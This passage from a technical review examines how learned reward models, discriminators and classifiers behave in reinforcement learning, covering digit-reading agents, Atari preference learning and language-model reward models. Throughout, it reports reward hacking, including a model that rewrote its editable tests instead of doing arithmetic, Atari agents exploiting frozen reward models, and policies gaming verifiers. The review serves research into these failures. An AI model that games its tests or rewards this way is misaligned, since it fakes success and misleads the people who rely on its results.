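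In one of their experiments, a model was given arithmetic puzzles and a file of tests that it could edit. The proxy reward ran the model's solution against its own copy of the test file, and the true reward used the original. Trained on the proxy alone, the model stopped doing the arithmetic and rewrote the tests. The proxy gap stayed above 96 percentage points even with a KL penalty. Damani and colleagues suggest that a cheating answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one, so the penalty for cheating is small. Adding the discriminator cut the gap to 1 point and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, close to that of an oracle-trained control. Cheating rose briefly around step 30, and the researchers think the discriminator then learned to recognise it as typical of the model. Only 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating, and a set in which cheating was common would not give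 the same protection.

The discriminator alone barely improved accuracy on these puzzles and did not improve it on a program-repair task, though it did teach the model to make small edits like those of human programmers. Damani and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations show the style of a repair but only imply its correctness. Bou and colleagues had more success without a verifier, but their tasks had short final answers that a capable judge could assess. A discriminator rewards resemblance to the examples, and how much this improves success depends on whether it can detect what makes them correct.

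The same limit applies to robots, where discriminators now compete with general-purpose visual reward models. *TAD* (2026), which trains a robot policy from a teacher's recorded movements, warns that a discriminator's accuracy and the robot's success at the task can diverge. Training also still takes a lot of compute and can be unstable. The method in *Escaping the Verifier* needs more training iterations than the same kind of training with a correct verifier, because the policy learns from a critic that is itself still learning. Damani and colleagues report that their engineering reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it.

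## An image-reading agent and a frozen copy of its classifier

When an agent and its classifier learn together, poor results can come from a partly trained classifier or from a hard task. Li, Zhao and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The title is their term for this kind of joint training.

In their main test, the agent has to recognise a handwritten digit in a 60 by 60 pixel image that also contains four fragments of other digits. It sees the image only through a 4 by 4 pixel window, which it moves 18 times, covering roughly 8% of the image at most before a classifier names the digit. The policy chooses where to look, and its reward depends on how much probability the classifier gives to the correct digit. *Active Vision for Embodied Agents Using Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2024), a dissertation that describes the experiments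 more fully, explains why the agent has only this small window. The 2014 design it is based on also had coarser views that could cover almost the whole image, which made it less important to learn where to look.

The classifier learns from the agent's glimpses. Early on, many of these show only background or clutter, which teach it little. An untrained classifier gives much the same reward whether or not the agent finds the digit, so the policy also has little to learn from.

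Li and colleagues use a classifier, which they call a discriminator, to predict which digit the agent was looking at, and every image is labelled with the correct digit. The discriminators described so far instead compare the agent's behaviour with an expert's.

### The oracle discriminator and the learned one

Let y be the correct digit and t the trajectory, meaning everything the agent saw and did in one episode. Before any glimpse, each of the ten digits has probability p(y) = 0.10. The oracle discriminator, p(y|t), is the probability that a perfect reasoner would give to y after seeing t. It stays at 0.10 if the glimpses reveal nothing about the digit and reaches 1 if they settle the matter. The learned classifier's estimate of the same probability is q(y|t). Each gives a logarithmic reward:

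oracle reward = log p(y|t) − log p(y)

learned reward = log q(y|t) − log p(y)

With natural logarithms, the reward is 0 for a probability of 0.10 and 2.30 for certainty. The average oracle reward over many episodes is the mutual information between digit and trajectory, which measures how much the glimpses reveal about the digit. The prior cancels when we subtract one reward from the other, so the error in the learned reward is

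log q(y|t) − log p(y|t)

Earlier work on such agents often used an accuracy-based reward, which is 1 if the classifier's top guess is correct and 0 otherwise. A lucky guess therefore earns the same reward as a confident correct answer.

### Swapping the classifier

Nobody can compute p(y|t) for these images, so Li and colleagues used a trained classifier as a stand-in:

1. They trained an agent and its classifier together until accuracy levelled off, after about 1,200 passes through the training images.
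2. They took the classifier from that run and froze its parameters.
3. They trained a new agent, replacing the probabilities from its own classifier with those from the frozen copy when computing the reward.
4. They plotted this agent's accuracy during training beside that of an agent rewarded in the ordinary way.

Li and colleagues call this swap "reward hacking", by which they mean only that researchers replace the source of the reward. The phrase usually refers to an agent exploiting its reward, and the procedure includes no test for that.

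With both the logarithmic and the accuracy-based reward, agents rewarded by a classifier still in training learned more slowly and ended up less accurate than agents rewarded by the frozen copy. Li and colleagues took the gap between the two learning curves as a measure of the harm from errors in the partly trained classifier's rewards. They then looked for a reward formula that would narrow the gap.

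### Why the logarithm magnifies errors

Write d for the classifier's error in probability, so that q = p + d, where p now stands for p(y|t). A second-order Taylor expansion approximates the logarithm near p by a straight line plus a correction for curvature:

log(p + d) ≈ log p + d/p − d²/(2p²)

Subtracting log p leaves the error in the logarithmic reward, d/p − d²/(2p²). Suppose that d averages zero and is as likely to be positive as negative. The first term then averages zero as well, but the second is always negative:

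average error ≈ −(average of d²) / (2p²)

variance of error ≈ (variance of d) / p² + (variance of d²) / (4p⁴)

Both grow quickly as p gets small. Li and colleagues instead propose the linear reward q(y|t) − p(y). Its error is d, which has mean zero and the same variance whatever p is.

If p = 0.10 and q is 0.15 or 0.05 equally often, the logarithmic reward is 0.41 too high when q = 0.15 and 0.69 too low when q = 0.05. Its average error is about −0.14, close to the −0.125 given by the expansion. The linear reward is 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low, so its average error is 0.

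Li and colleagues also compare the raw variances of the two rewards, but this is weak evidence because multiplying a reward by ten raises its variance a hundredfold without changing which behaviour it favours. A fairer measure is the typical error as a share of the distance between the reward at chance and the reward at certainty. At p = 0.10, this share is 24% for the logarithmic reward and 6% for the linear one. At p = 0.90, with the same errors of 0.05 in q, the figures are about 2% and 6%. The logarithmic reward is therefore noisier when the agent has learned little about the digit, as in most trajectories early in training, and less noisy when the agent is nearly sure.

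The derivation requires the classifier's errors to average zero at each value of p. Li and colleagues checked the average by comparing the learning classifier with the frozen copy on 1,000 test images at each of four points in training. Pooled over all trajectories, the differences averaged close to zero and were nearly symmetric, except at the very start. But the errors cannot average zero near the top of the scale, because a classifier can only underrate a trajectory that leaves no doubt about the digit. An immature classifier whose estimates stay too close to 0.10 underrates informative trajectories and overrates misleading ones, and these errors can cancel in the pooled average.

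### The clipped linear reward and its results

The reward that Li and colleagues recommend has one more feature:

clipped linear reward = max(q(y|t) − p(y), 0)

They reason that the correct digit produced the glimpses, so an oracle would rarely give it less than its starting probability of 0.10. An estimate below that is probably a mistake, so the clip replaces the penalty with zero.

Clipping biases the linear reward, which the argument for that reward does not account for. In the worked example, the clipped linear reward is 0.05 or 0 while the oracle's is 0, so clipping makes it too high by 0.025 on average, though it also halves the spread of the error. The main comparisons also used a clipped logarithmic reward, which in the same example is too high by about 0.20 on average instead of too low by 0.14. The formula derived above therefore does not apply to the clipped logarithmic reward,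 but the linear reward still has the smaller error relative to its range, 3% against 9%.

Every experiment trained each method three times, using different random seeds. On the digit task, the clipped linear reward gave the fastest learning and the highest accuracy, both for the agent with 18 fixed moves and for one that could stop early. Li and colleagues also tried nine functions for turning the probability into a reward. The linear function did best, functions with a similar shape did well, and the logarithm and the sixth power did worst. The sixth power suppresses noise, but it also reduces every probability below 0.5 to almost zero, so the agent cannot tell a slightly useful glimpse from a useless one.

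The linear reward could produce a better result even if noise wasn't the problem, because the two formulas reward different behaviour and the linear one may be a more suitable goal. Suppose one policy identifies the digit with certainty in half its episodes and learns nothing in the rest, while another always narrows the choice to three equally likely digits. With an oracle, the logarithmic reward slightly favours the second policy (an average of 1.20 against 1.15), while the linear reward favours the first (0.45 against 0.23).

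Swapping in the frozen copy helps to rule this out. Agents trained with it performed similarly whether their reward was linear, logarithmic or accuracy-based. Their results diverged only when each agent relied on its own classifier, which was still learning, and the linear agent stayed much closer to its frozen-copy counterpart than the others did to theirs. This is good evidence that the linear reward does better on digits because it works better with a classifier that is still learning.

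#### Skill discovery and DISDAIN

The largest improvement came in a task with no outside goal. An agent starts in the corner of a small grid of four rooms, receives one of 128 labels at random and moves for 20 steps. A classifier then guesses the label from the agent's final position alone. The agent gets a higher reward when the guess is good, so it should learn to reach a different place for each label. Each place it can reliably reach and tell apart counts as a skill. It can reach 103 of the 104 positions within 20 steps, so it can learn at most 103 skills.

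Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021) found in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* that agents with the logarithmic reward learned fewer than 30 skills and barely left the first room. The researchers attribute this to what they call pessimistic exploration. A classifier has no data about a place the agent has never visited, so it predicts poorly there and the agent receives little reward, even if the place would make an excellent new skill.

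Their remedy, DISDAIN (discriminator disagreement intrinsic reward), trains several classifiers and pays the agent a bonus where they disagree:

bonus = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. If one classifier puts all its probability on label 5 and another puts all of it on label 9, their average is an even split with an entropy of 0.69. Each prediction alone has an entropy of 0, so the bonus, which is the difference, is 0.69. More data would settle this disagreement. If both classifiers give an even split, the bonus is 0, because the agent ends up in the same place for both labels. With two classifiers and this bonus, agents learned about three times as many skills, averaged over the best 10 of 20 runs. An ensemble without the bonus helped only a little.

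Li and colleagues matched DISDAIN almost exactly with a single classifier and the clipped linear reward, and far outperformed the clipped logarithmic reward. They attribute this to the larger number of classes, 128 compared with ten for digits, which often makes p(y|t) close to zero. If the classifier's estimate is equally likely to be 0.005 too high or too low, the logarithmic reward falls on average by about 0.001 at p = 0.10 and by about 0.26 at p = 1/128.

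Noise may be only part of the explanation. Suppose an agent has learned 30 skills and spreads the 128 labels evenly over them. Its logarithmic reward is then 70% of the maximum, while its linear reward is 23%. If a new place might yield either the maximum reward or nothing, trying it is worthwhile only when the chance of success exceeds 70% under the logarithmic reward, or 23% under the linear one. The linear reward would therefore encourage more exploration even if the classifier's errors were the same. Li and colleagues ran the swap only on the digit task, so they did not separate these two explanations here.

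Noise alone also does not explain the effect of clipping well. According to Li, clipping the linear reward added about 23 skills, although the largest penalty it can remove is 1/128. Exploration is a better explanation, because when nothing yet earns a reward, even a tiny penalty can turn the agent away from new places. Clipping the logarithmic reward added only about 1.5 skills. Strouse and colleagues also clipped the logarithmic reward, and first argued that this brought the learned objective closer to the true one. They later withdrew the argument, which holds for clipping the average reward but not for clipping each reward separately, and now describe the clip as a heuristic.

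Both groups calculate skill counts from the learned classifier's rewards, so the measure depends on the model that trained the agent. Strouse and colleagues therefore added a more direct test. They chose a target position, had the classifier pick the matching skill, and checked whether the agent could reach the target using that skill. Agents with higher skill counts did better on this test.

#### Counting objects from a robot's view

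In the third task, a simulated humanoid robot counts cubes of a given kind on a table. Larger cubes often hide the ones it has to count, so it can take up to six steps of 30 degrees around the table before it chooses one of seven possible answers. The agent again learned fastest and reached the highest final accuracy with the clipped linear reward. In Li's examples, the agent trained on the accuracy-based reward answered without moving, and the one trained on the logarithmic reward stopped before it had seen enough.

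Clipping lowered the logarithmic reward's accuracy by about 3.5% on this task, so the linear reward's lead over the unclipped version would be smaller.

### The same choice in language models

Li listed language model training as a test of the linear reward that had yet to be done. Developers have since faced a similar choice between a probability and its logarithm. In their methods, a language model writes out its reasoning, and the reward is based on the probability it then assigns to the known correct answer, so the same model acts as policy and classifier. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) uses the probability, which corresponds to the linear reward, while *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the logarithm.

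*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared training on the probability with training on its logarithm, using models with about 3 billion parameters. Each method was run twice on mathematics problems with short answers. When one model, Llama, always chose the likeliest next token, it solved 44.2% of problems from a standard set after training on the probability and 43.3% after training on its logarithm. When it sampled its answers at random from its own probabilities, the figures were 41.4% and 34.7%. On short answers, the plain probability had a clear advantage only with random sampling.

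On long mathematical proofs, the models learned almost nothing from the plain probability. The probability of an entire answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of about 0.00003. Raising each token's probability to 0.95 is a big improvement, but the total is still only 0.006. The logarithm of the total rises from −10.5 to −5.1, which is a large enough change to learn from. The change is large because the logarithm is steep near zero, which is also why it magnifies errors on the digit task.

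The logarithmic reward still did not improve the models' reasoning about proofs. It only matched ordinary training on the reference answers, and Llama's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9. *RLPR* (2025) instead averages the probabilities of the individual tokens, because a reward based on their product varied too much and reacted strongly to small changes such as synonyms. In tests by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, a reward of this kind came close to the logarithmic reward on long answers. The best formula therefore depends on both how small and how noisy the probabilities are.

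### What the distance between the curves measures

If the frozen copy were an oracle, the distance between the two learning curves would be the shortfall in accuracy. But the copy is an ordinary classifier that has finished training, and it may have errors of its own. The distance is then

shortfall with the learning classifier − shortfall with the frozen copy

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent would reach 95% accuracy with a true oracle, 88% with the frozen copy, and 85% with a learning classifier. The curves for the two classifiers end 3 points apart, but the agent with the learning classifier falls 10 points short of the one with the oracle. Comparing the two curves misses the other 7 points, which come from mistakes common to both classifiers.

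The check on whether errors average to zero has the same weakness. If a fragment of clutter leads both classifiers to give the correct digit a probability of 0.4 when the oracle would give 0.1, the measured difference is zero but the real error is 0.3. The two classifiers are likely to share mistakes because they have the same design and learn the same task. As the learning classifier continues to train, it may also come to resemble the copy, including its faults.

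The swap also gives the agent a reward that is more accurate than a classifier at the start of training and that never changes. Either difference could speed up learning. Researchers could separate the two effects by freezing a classifier early in training and using it as the reward. If this fixed but inaccurate reward also helped, part of the gap would come from the reward changing during training rather than from the size of its errors.

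The swap still gives a reasonable estimate of what an agent loses because its classifier is immature, at least on the digit task, but it does not measure how far an agent could exploit the classifier. Errors that average zero make learning slower and less reliable, but they don't consistently reward any particular mistake. Exploitation needs a systematic error that over-rewards the same behaviour each time, as when a success classifier accepts a hidden gripper on every attempt. The analysis assumes there are no such errors, and the swap cannot detect them if the frozen copy has them too.

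The digit task also leaves the agent little to exploit, because the reward depends on the probability the classifier gives the correct digit, not on its confidence in whichever digit it favours. With the unclipped logarithmic reward, the difference between the learned reward and the oracle reward, averaged over all the fresh images that could have produced the same glimpses, is the negative of the KL divergence between the oracle's probabilities and the classifier's. This is never positive, so the proxy gap cannot rise above zero, however the agent moves its window. Strouse and colleagues use the same fact when they describe the learned objective as a lower bound on the true one. The guarantee does not cover images that the classifier has memorised.

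The linear reward lacks this guarantee. If the glimpses leave a 60% chance of a 3 and a 40% chance of an 8, an oracle gives the correct digit an average probability of 0.52 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). An overconfident classifier that gives 3 a probability of 1 averages 0.60, so the agent's reward is slightly too high. The average still cannot exceed the probability of the most likely digit, so the agent cannot earn a high reward from glimpses that reveal nothing.

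In these tasks, the greater danger is that the classifier underrates good behaviour it has not seen before, as in the four rooms. The success classifiers and imitation discriminators of the previous section had no correct label for each new attempt, so they could keep overrating a failure. That is one reason to be careful about extending the digit result to other reward models. Training on a frozen copy has often made Atari agents and language models worse.

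## Atari agents and language models trained on a frozen reward model

Atari games suit experiments on learned rewards because each game has a built-in score, which researchers can hide during training and use afterwards to check what the agent achieved. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, did this with nine games. Six of them (Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert and Seaquest) had appeared in earlier work on learned rewards. The other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, are hard to explore without help.

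### Joint training on nine games

The reward model learns from preferences between pairs of clips, each 25 steps long, or about 1.7 seconds. An annotator picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or sets the pair aside as impossible to compare. In most runs, the annotator was a program that always picked the clip with more points. In others, human contractors judged the clips. The model takes in the screen, outputs a reward for each step, and learns from the annotator's choices through the Bradley-Terry formula.

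A black patch hides the score from the agent, which also gets no signal when it loses a life or the game ends. In the main version of the method, the agent starts by imitating three to nine games that an expert recorded. It then trains together with the reward model in a loop:

1. The agent practises for 100,000 steps while the reward model stays fixed.
2. The program draws pairs of clips at random from this practice.
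3. The annotator labels the pairs, which join a growing store of comparisons.
4. The reward model trains on the whole store.

The loop runs 500 times, for 50 million steps in total. The annotator labels 500 pairs of clips before the loop starts and 6,300 during it. The labeling rate during the loop falls from roughly 50 pairs per round to about 5. The labeled clips cover less than 1% of the agent's experience.

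Ibarz and colleagues also list scores for the same learning algorithm trained on the real game score. The table compares these scores with those of agents trained on the program's labels.

| Game | Learned reward | Real score as reward | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 1,070 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 225 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 730 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,000 |
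| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 1,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | −8 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | −9,500 |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 7,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 11,900 |

Agents trained on the learned reward did worse than the control in seven games and better in two. Ibarz and colleagues warn that the comparison is uneven because the control received the true reward at every step. The shortfall therefore reflects the small number of labels as well as any exploitation of the learned reward.

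### Four reasons for a low score

An agent trained on a learned reward can score badly for four reasons, according to Ibarz and colleagues:

- **Poor fit:** the reward model fails to reproduce the annotator's choices.
- **Poor optimisation:** the agent fails to earn much of the learned reward.
- **Mislabelling:** the annotator makes mistakes.
- **A different goal:** the annotator wants something other than a high score.

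With labels from the program, the problem can't be mislabelling or a labeller with a different goal. To check how well the learned reward fit the true reward, the researchers plotted one against the other for stretches of play from a finished agent. A learned reward has no fixed zero or unit, so the points would fall on a straight line, however steep, if the two agreed perfectly. With the program's labels, most games came reasonably close to a straight line, especially over stretches of 1,000 steps, so poor fit was not the main problem in those games.

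Prediction error was a less useful guide. In Enduro, a racing game, the reward model's training loss was more than four times the lowest possible value. The model missed one-point differences between similar clips, but it recognised crashes, and the agent played well. Clip comparisons give little information about the size of a reward, since 10 points against 11 gets the same label as 10 against 100. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agents never learned to resurface. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this partly to the comparisons not showing how much more the agent could earn by bringing divers to the surface than by shooting enemies.

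Where the contractors' labels produced a worse reward model than the program's labels, the contractors had either made mistakes or judged by a different goal. To tell these apart, the researchers made the program give wrong labels at set rates. The contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of comparisons, and errors at that rate did little harm in most games but significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

Other differences came from what the contractors wanted. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so an agent could sometimes gain reward by missing the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive.

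All the points in these plots come from agents that trained alongside the reward model, so we can infer little from a close fit about how the model would reward behaviour those agents never tried.

### A new agent on the best frozen model

To test the reward models further, Ibarz and colleagues froze the one from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent had an advantage over the jointly trained agents because its reward model had already learned from all 6,800 labels and came from the best run. The jointly trained agents' results were averages over several runs.

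The new agents trained on the frozen reward model did not do significantly better than the jointly trained ones in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed, which is reward hacking. The published curves show only one run for each of these games, so we can't tell from them how much the timing of the collapse varies. The curves for predicted reward and game score can be compared only by their direction, not by the size of the gap between them.

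Ibarz and colleagues attribute the loopholes to imprecisely timed rewards. A reward model can fit its labels and still have this flaw. Suppose that picking up a key is worth 1 point, but the reward model gives 0.2 for each of the five steps leading up to it. A clip of the agent walking straight to the key earns the correct total of 1, but an agent that hovers just short of the key for 25 steps earns 5 without ever picking it up. The mistake would show up in the labels only if the annotator saw a clip of an agent hovering.

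With joint training, the annotator soon sees clips of the agent hovering. Once hovering takes up half of the agent's play, about three-quarters of randomly drawn pairs contain at least one clip of it. The annotator ranks such a clip below one in which the agent collects the key, and training on these comparisons lowers the predicted reward for hovering. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent hacking only with frozen reward models. During joint training, they saw the score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when labels contained errors.

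The swap ended the labelling and also replaced the agent that had shaped the reward model with a new one. The earlier test by Christiano and colleagues, in which Pong agents learned to play endless volleys, changed only the labelling. It used as many comparisons as their standard method, 5,500 for each Atari game, but gathered them all at the start of training. Christiano and colleagues attribute the failure to changes in the agent's behaviour during training, which meant the early comparisons covered only part of what mattered later. Ibarz and colleagues later showed that even labels from a whole training run may not be enough if they describe a different agent's play.

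### Why freezing helped on digits and hurt in Atari

The agent that read digits through a small window learned better from a frozen classifier than from one still in training. The opposite was true in Atari, partly because the agent has a wider range of behaviour. The digit agent could only choose where to look, whereas an Atari agent can reach thousands of situations and collect a mistaken reward again at every step.

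The frozen models also differed in their training data. The digit classifier was trained on glimpses from a whole run, and a new agent looking at the same kind of image would probably produce similar glimpses. A new Atari agent starting from scratch could take a different route through the game from the one agent whose play, in a small sample, was used to train the reward model.

Freezing also cut off different information in the two settings. In the digit task, the researchers still supplied the correct digit for every image, and the reward depended on the probability of that digit, so each reward still used the true label. In Atari, information about the score reached the learned reward only through the comparisons. Freezing the model cut off that information, so nothing could then correct a loophole.

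The joint training runs also had different starting points. The digit classifier began untrained, so a finished copy was a large improvement. The Atari reward model had trained on at least 500 comparisons before the agent started practising on it, so a finished copy could improve on it less.

A frozen reward model can work well if the agent doesn't reach the situations the model gets wrong. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports that agents trained on a frozen reward model matched agents trained on the true reward in five of seven tasks, but that performance collapsed where the model contained errors.

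The length of training also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies on reward functions that its method had corrected. Extra training improved the policy in a simulated pandemic, but in a simulated glucose-monitoring task the policy got worse when training ran much longer than the run that had produced the correction.

### Frozen and updated reward models for language models

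A language model can produce far more outputs than any reward model sees in training, so its situation resembles the Atari agent's.

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, on 10,000 mathematics problems to compare a frozen reward model with an updated one. The reward model estimates the probability that a response is right, given the question and the correct answer. They kept it frozen in one set of runs and, in the other, trained it at every step on pairs of right and wrong responses.

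A rule-based checker selected correct responses from the policy's output by comparing each response's final answer with the correct one. An assistant language model then altered each selected response to reach a wrong answer, and the checker confirmed that the new answer no longer matched. In a separate test, 96% of the responses that the checker accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all correct responses. Hong and colleagues therefore used the accepted responses as good examples, but did not treat the policy's rejected responses as failures.

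The table gives average accuracy in percent over five mathematics tests. The averages were recalculated from the individual scores because two of the paper's averages do not match them. For example, the paper gives 38.9 instead of 29.2 for the frozen Qwen run.

| Reward used in training | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Updated reward model | 58.0 | 42.7 |
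| Rule-based checker alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |

The Qwen run with the frozen reward model failed at around step 120. Its accuracy on the MATH500 test fell from 58% to below 52%, while its average training reward jumped to nearly 1. By the final evaluation, accuracy was 29.7%. With the updated reward model, the average reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

Updating the reward model made a large difference to the policy that did not show up in the reward model's test accuracy. The model judged 89.4% of responses correctly on a standard benchmark before training, and the updated version stayed at about 89.7% throughout.

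It is less clear how the updates prevented the collapse. The wrong responses came from the assistant model, so the reward model did not train directly on the policy's own exploits as examples of failure. The updated reward model also beat the rule-based checker by only about half a percentage point. The updates mostly helped by keeping the learned reward usable, and a developer with a reliable checker could have avoided the collapse by using the checker alone.

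#### Rewards for each token

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, studied a reward model that scores every token of an answer, which they call a process reward model. Their method, PRIME, needs no labels for individual tokens. It uses two language models, a reward model and a fixed reference model, and computes

reward for a token = k × log(probability under the reward model / probability under the reference model)

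Here k is a constant. The reward model is trained so that the sum of these rewards over the whole answer predicts whether the answer is correct. It trains on the policy's latest attempts, which are labeled by comparing answers with known solutions or running code on test cases.

To test the updates, the researchers first trained a reward model on an additional 500,000 examples from other language models. They then used it both frozen and with continued updates. The frozen version was at first highly accurate at telling right answers from wrong ones, but its accuracy fell gradually over roughly 200 steps as the policy changed. The updated version became more accurate, and the policy trained with it did better.

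The run with a frozen reward model did not collapse, unlike the one in *Cooper*, probably because PRIME also adds the checker's result for each final answer to the token rewards. A flawed reward model can distort training, but a wrong answer still earns no reward for correctness.

The best results came from a reward model trained without the 500,000 extra examples, which started as a copy of the same language model as the policy. Cui and colleagues suggest that this reduced the mismatch, because the reward model learned only from the policy's own attempts. At the start it is identical to the reference model, so every token reward is zero, and freezing it there would amount to training on the checker alone. After 240 steps, policies trained with the updated model averaged 41.0% on seven tests, against 36.9% with the checker alone. This difference measures what the token rewards add, not how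 far a policy could exploit a frozen model.

#### Why a perfect frozen discriminator can still fail

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to imitate GPT-5-Chat. The run with a frozen discriminator broke down after about 300 steps, and the model produced very long answers. Too little discriminator training is unlikely to explain this, because the frozen discriminator had trained for two passes through the data on the student's early answers, while the co-trained one had only a single warm-up pass before it began to supply rewards.

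A result proved in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* suggests another explanation. A perfect discriminator of this kind gives an answer the reward

log(probability under the teacher / probability under the student that supplied the failures)

plus a constant for each question. Suppose, as an invented example, that the teacher writes long answers 40% of the time and the early student 10%. A long answer then earns log(0.4/0.1), or 1.39, and a short one earns log(0.6/0.9), or −0.41. If the discriminator is frozen, these rewards never change, so the student earns most by always writing long answers, although the teacher does so only 40% of the time. With a co-trained discriminator, both rewards are zero once the student reaches 40%, and beyond that point short answers earn more.

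The frozen discriminator makes no classification error in this example, but its reward only indicates which way the early student should change, not where to stop. A KL penalty for moving away from the early student can set the stopping point. Under the formula for the optimal policy given earlier, a penalty coefficient of b = 1 leads to exactly 40% long answers, b = 0.5 to 80%, and b = 0.1 to almost 100%. Coefficients in practice can be far smaller, and *Persistent Negatives* uses 0.001.

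When half of each discriminator batch came from that paper's pool of past comparisons, the students' average scores rose by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over ordinary co-training. In one run, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times.

#### Reward models that fall behind

A policy may have enough time to exploit a reward model between periodic updates. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) alternates between training a reward model on the current policy's attempts and training the policy on that reward model. With a reward model trained on 10,000 attempts, the reward kept rising within a single round of policy training, while the real success rate peaked and then fell. The paper attributes this to the reward model having trained on too few attempts and the policy having moved too far from them.

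*EvoRS* (2026) reports the experiment closest to the Atari swap. It trains language models on open-ended tasks with a reward system that changes during training, including its grading criteria and how it combines their scores. The researchers took the final reward system from a finished run and used it unchanged from the start of another. The resulting policy scored 0.7 points lower on one measure and 5.1 points lower on CoSER, a role-playing benchmark. As in Atari, the final reward system was not the best one to train on from the beginning, although the drop in scores was modest here.

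### What an update has to add

The successful updates described so far all used information that the policy could not change. This was the game score or a person's judgement in Atari, a known answer in mathematics, and a text by the teacher in imitation. A checker assesses the policy's own answer, while a teacher's text only provides an example for comparison.

A checker's labels can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, report that rule-based checkers in mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer but on average reject 7% to 14% of correct ones, depending on the checker. PRIME uses both acceptances and rejections as labels, so its reward model can be trained on a correct answer labeled as wrong because its format was unexpected. *Cooper* mostly avoids this by using altered answers as its wrong examples.

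Where no checker exists, another language model can judge the responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) studied clinical counselling and creative writing. Training on a preference model alone continuously raised that model's score, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. In the paper's method, a language model periodically reads the policy's responses and writes penalties for undesirable behaviour that the preference model seems to reward. A judge model then applies the penalties to every response. This allowed longer training and gave better final results. The method still helped after the researchers retrained the preference model on the behaviours they had found, but it depends on the quality of both language models' judgements.

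A reward model can be updated without outside information. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) rewards a language model for self-certainty, a measure of confidence in its own answer. When a fixed copy of the original model measured the confidence, the policy learned at around step 100 to raise its score by adding an already solved problem to its answer. This did not happen when the current policy measured its own confidence, and training remained stable.

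That result shows that a changing reward can remove a particular loophole without new labels, but confidence is still not a reliable sign of correctness. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained models on self-certainty in programming tasks and found that performance deteriorated. Sampling 8, 12 or 16 attempts per problem gave similarly poor results, and a KL penalty slowed the rise in self-certainty but didn't fully prevent the decline in performance.

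Updating the reward model can even create the loophole. *LVRPO* (2026) trains an image generator with rewards from SigLIP 2, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. The generated images kept their meaning when SigLIP 2 was frozen. When it was trained alongside the generator, however, it drifted within 1,500 steps. The generator learned to produce fine checkerboard patterns that scored higher than natural images, and the total reward rose sharply. According to the paper, a trainable reward model can change to fit whatever the generator currently produces, so it doesn't provide the stable standard that a frozen one does.

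This is the reverse of the Atari result, plausibly because the updates came from a different source. In Atari, the annotator judged tricks by the game score, so each new label could lower the reward for a trick. In the image experiment, the reward model could move towards the generator's mistakes. A direct test would start with two identical reward models and update both on the same outputs, one with correct labels and the other with labels from its own predictions. If only the correct labels prevented hacking, that would indicate that the new information mattered, not just the change in the reward.

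## New agents trained on an old reward function

A reward model that helped train one good agent can fail to train another. Ibarz and colleagues saw this in three Atari games, but it was a small part of their paper. This failure is the main subject of *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023).

The agent that trains alongside the reward model is called the sampler because its behaviour supplies the clips for comparison. The relearner is a new agent that starts from random parameters and trains on a frozen copy of the finished reward model. Both agents are then scored with the true reward.

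A developer who only needs a policy for one environment can keep the sampler and discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method that works only if the sampler is kept learns a policy rather than a reward function. A learned reward function should also be able to train an agent with a different design or a stronger learning algorithm. Their test is easier, because the relearner uses the same environment as the sampler and, in the robot experiments, the same algorithm.

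### More practice for the sampler, worse relearners

The main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot whose true reward rises with forward speed and falls with effort. A program compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips over 50 rounds, choosing one clip from each pair at random, with probabilities set by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to their true scores. Between rounds, the sampler trained on the current reward model. McKinney and colleagues varied the total amount of training but kept the number of comparisons fixed. A total of 1 million training steps meant about 20,000 per round, and 8 million meant about 160,000.

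For each amount of practice, the experiment trained ten reward models and five relearners on each, for a total of 50 relearners per setting. More practice raised the sampler's true return and lowered the relearners'. A developer who chose the reward model whose sampler performed best would therefore have tended to pick one that was worse for training new agents.

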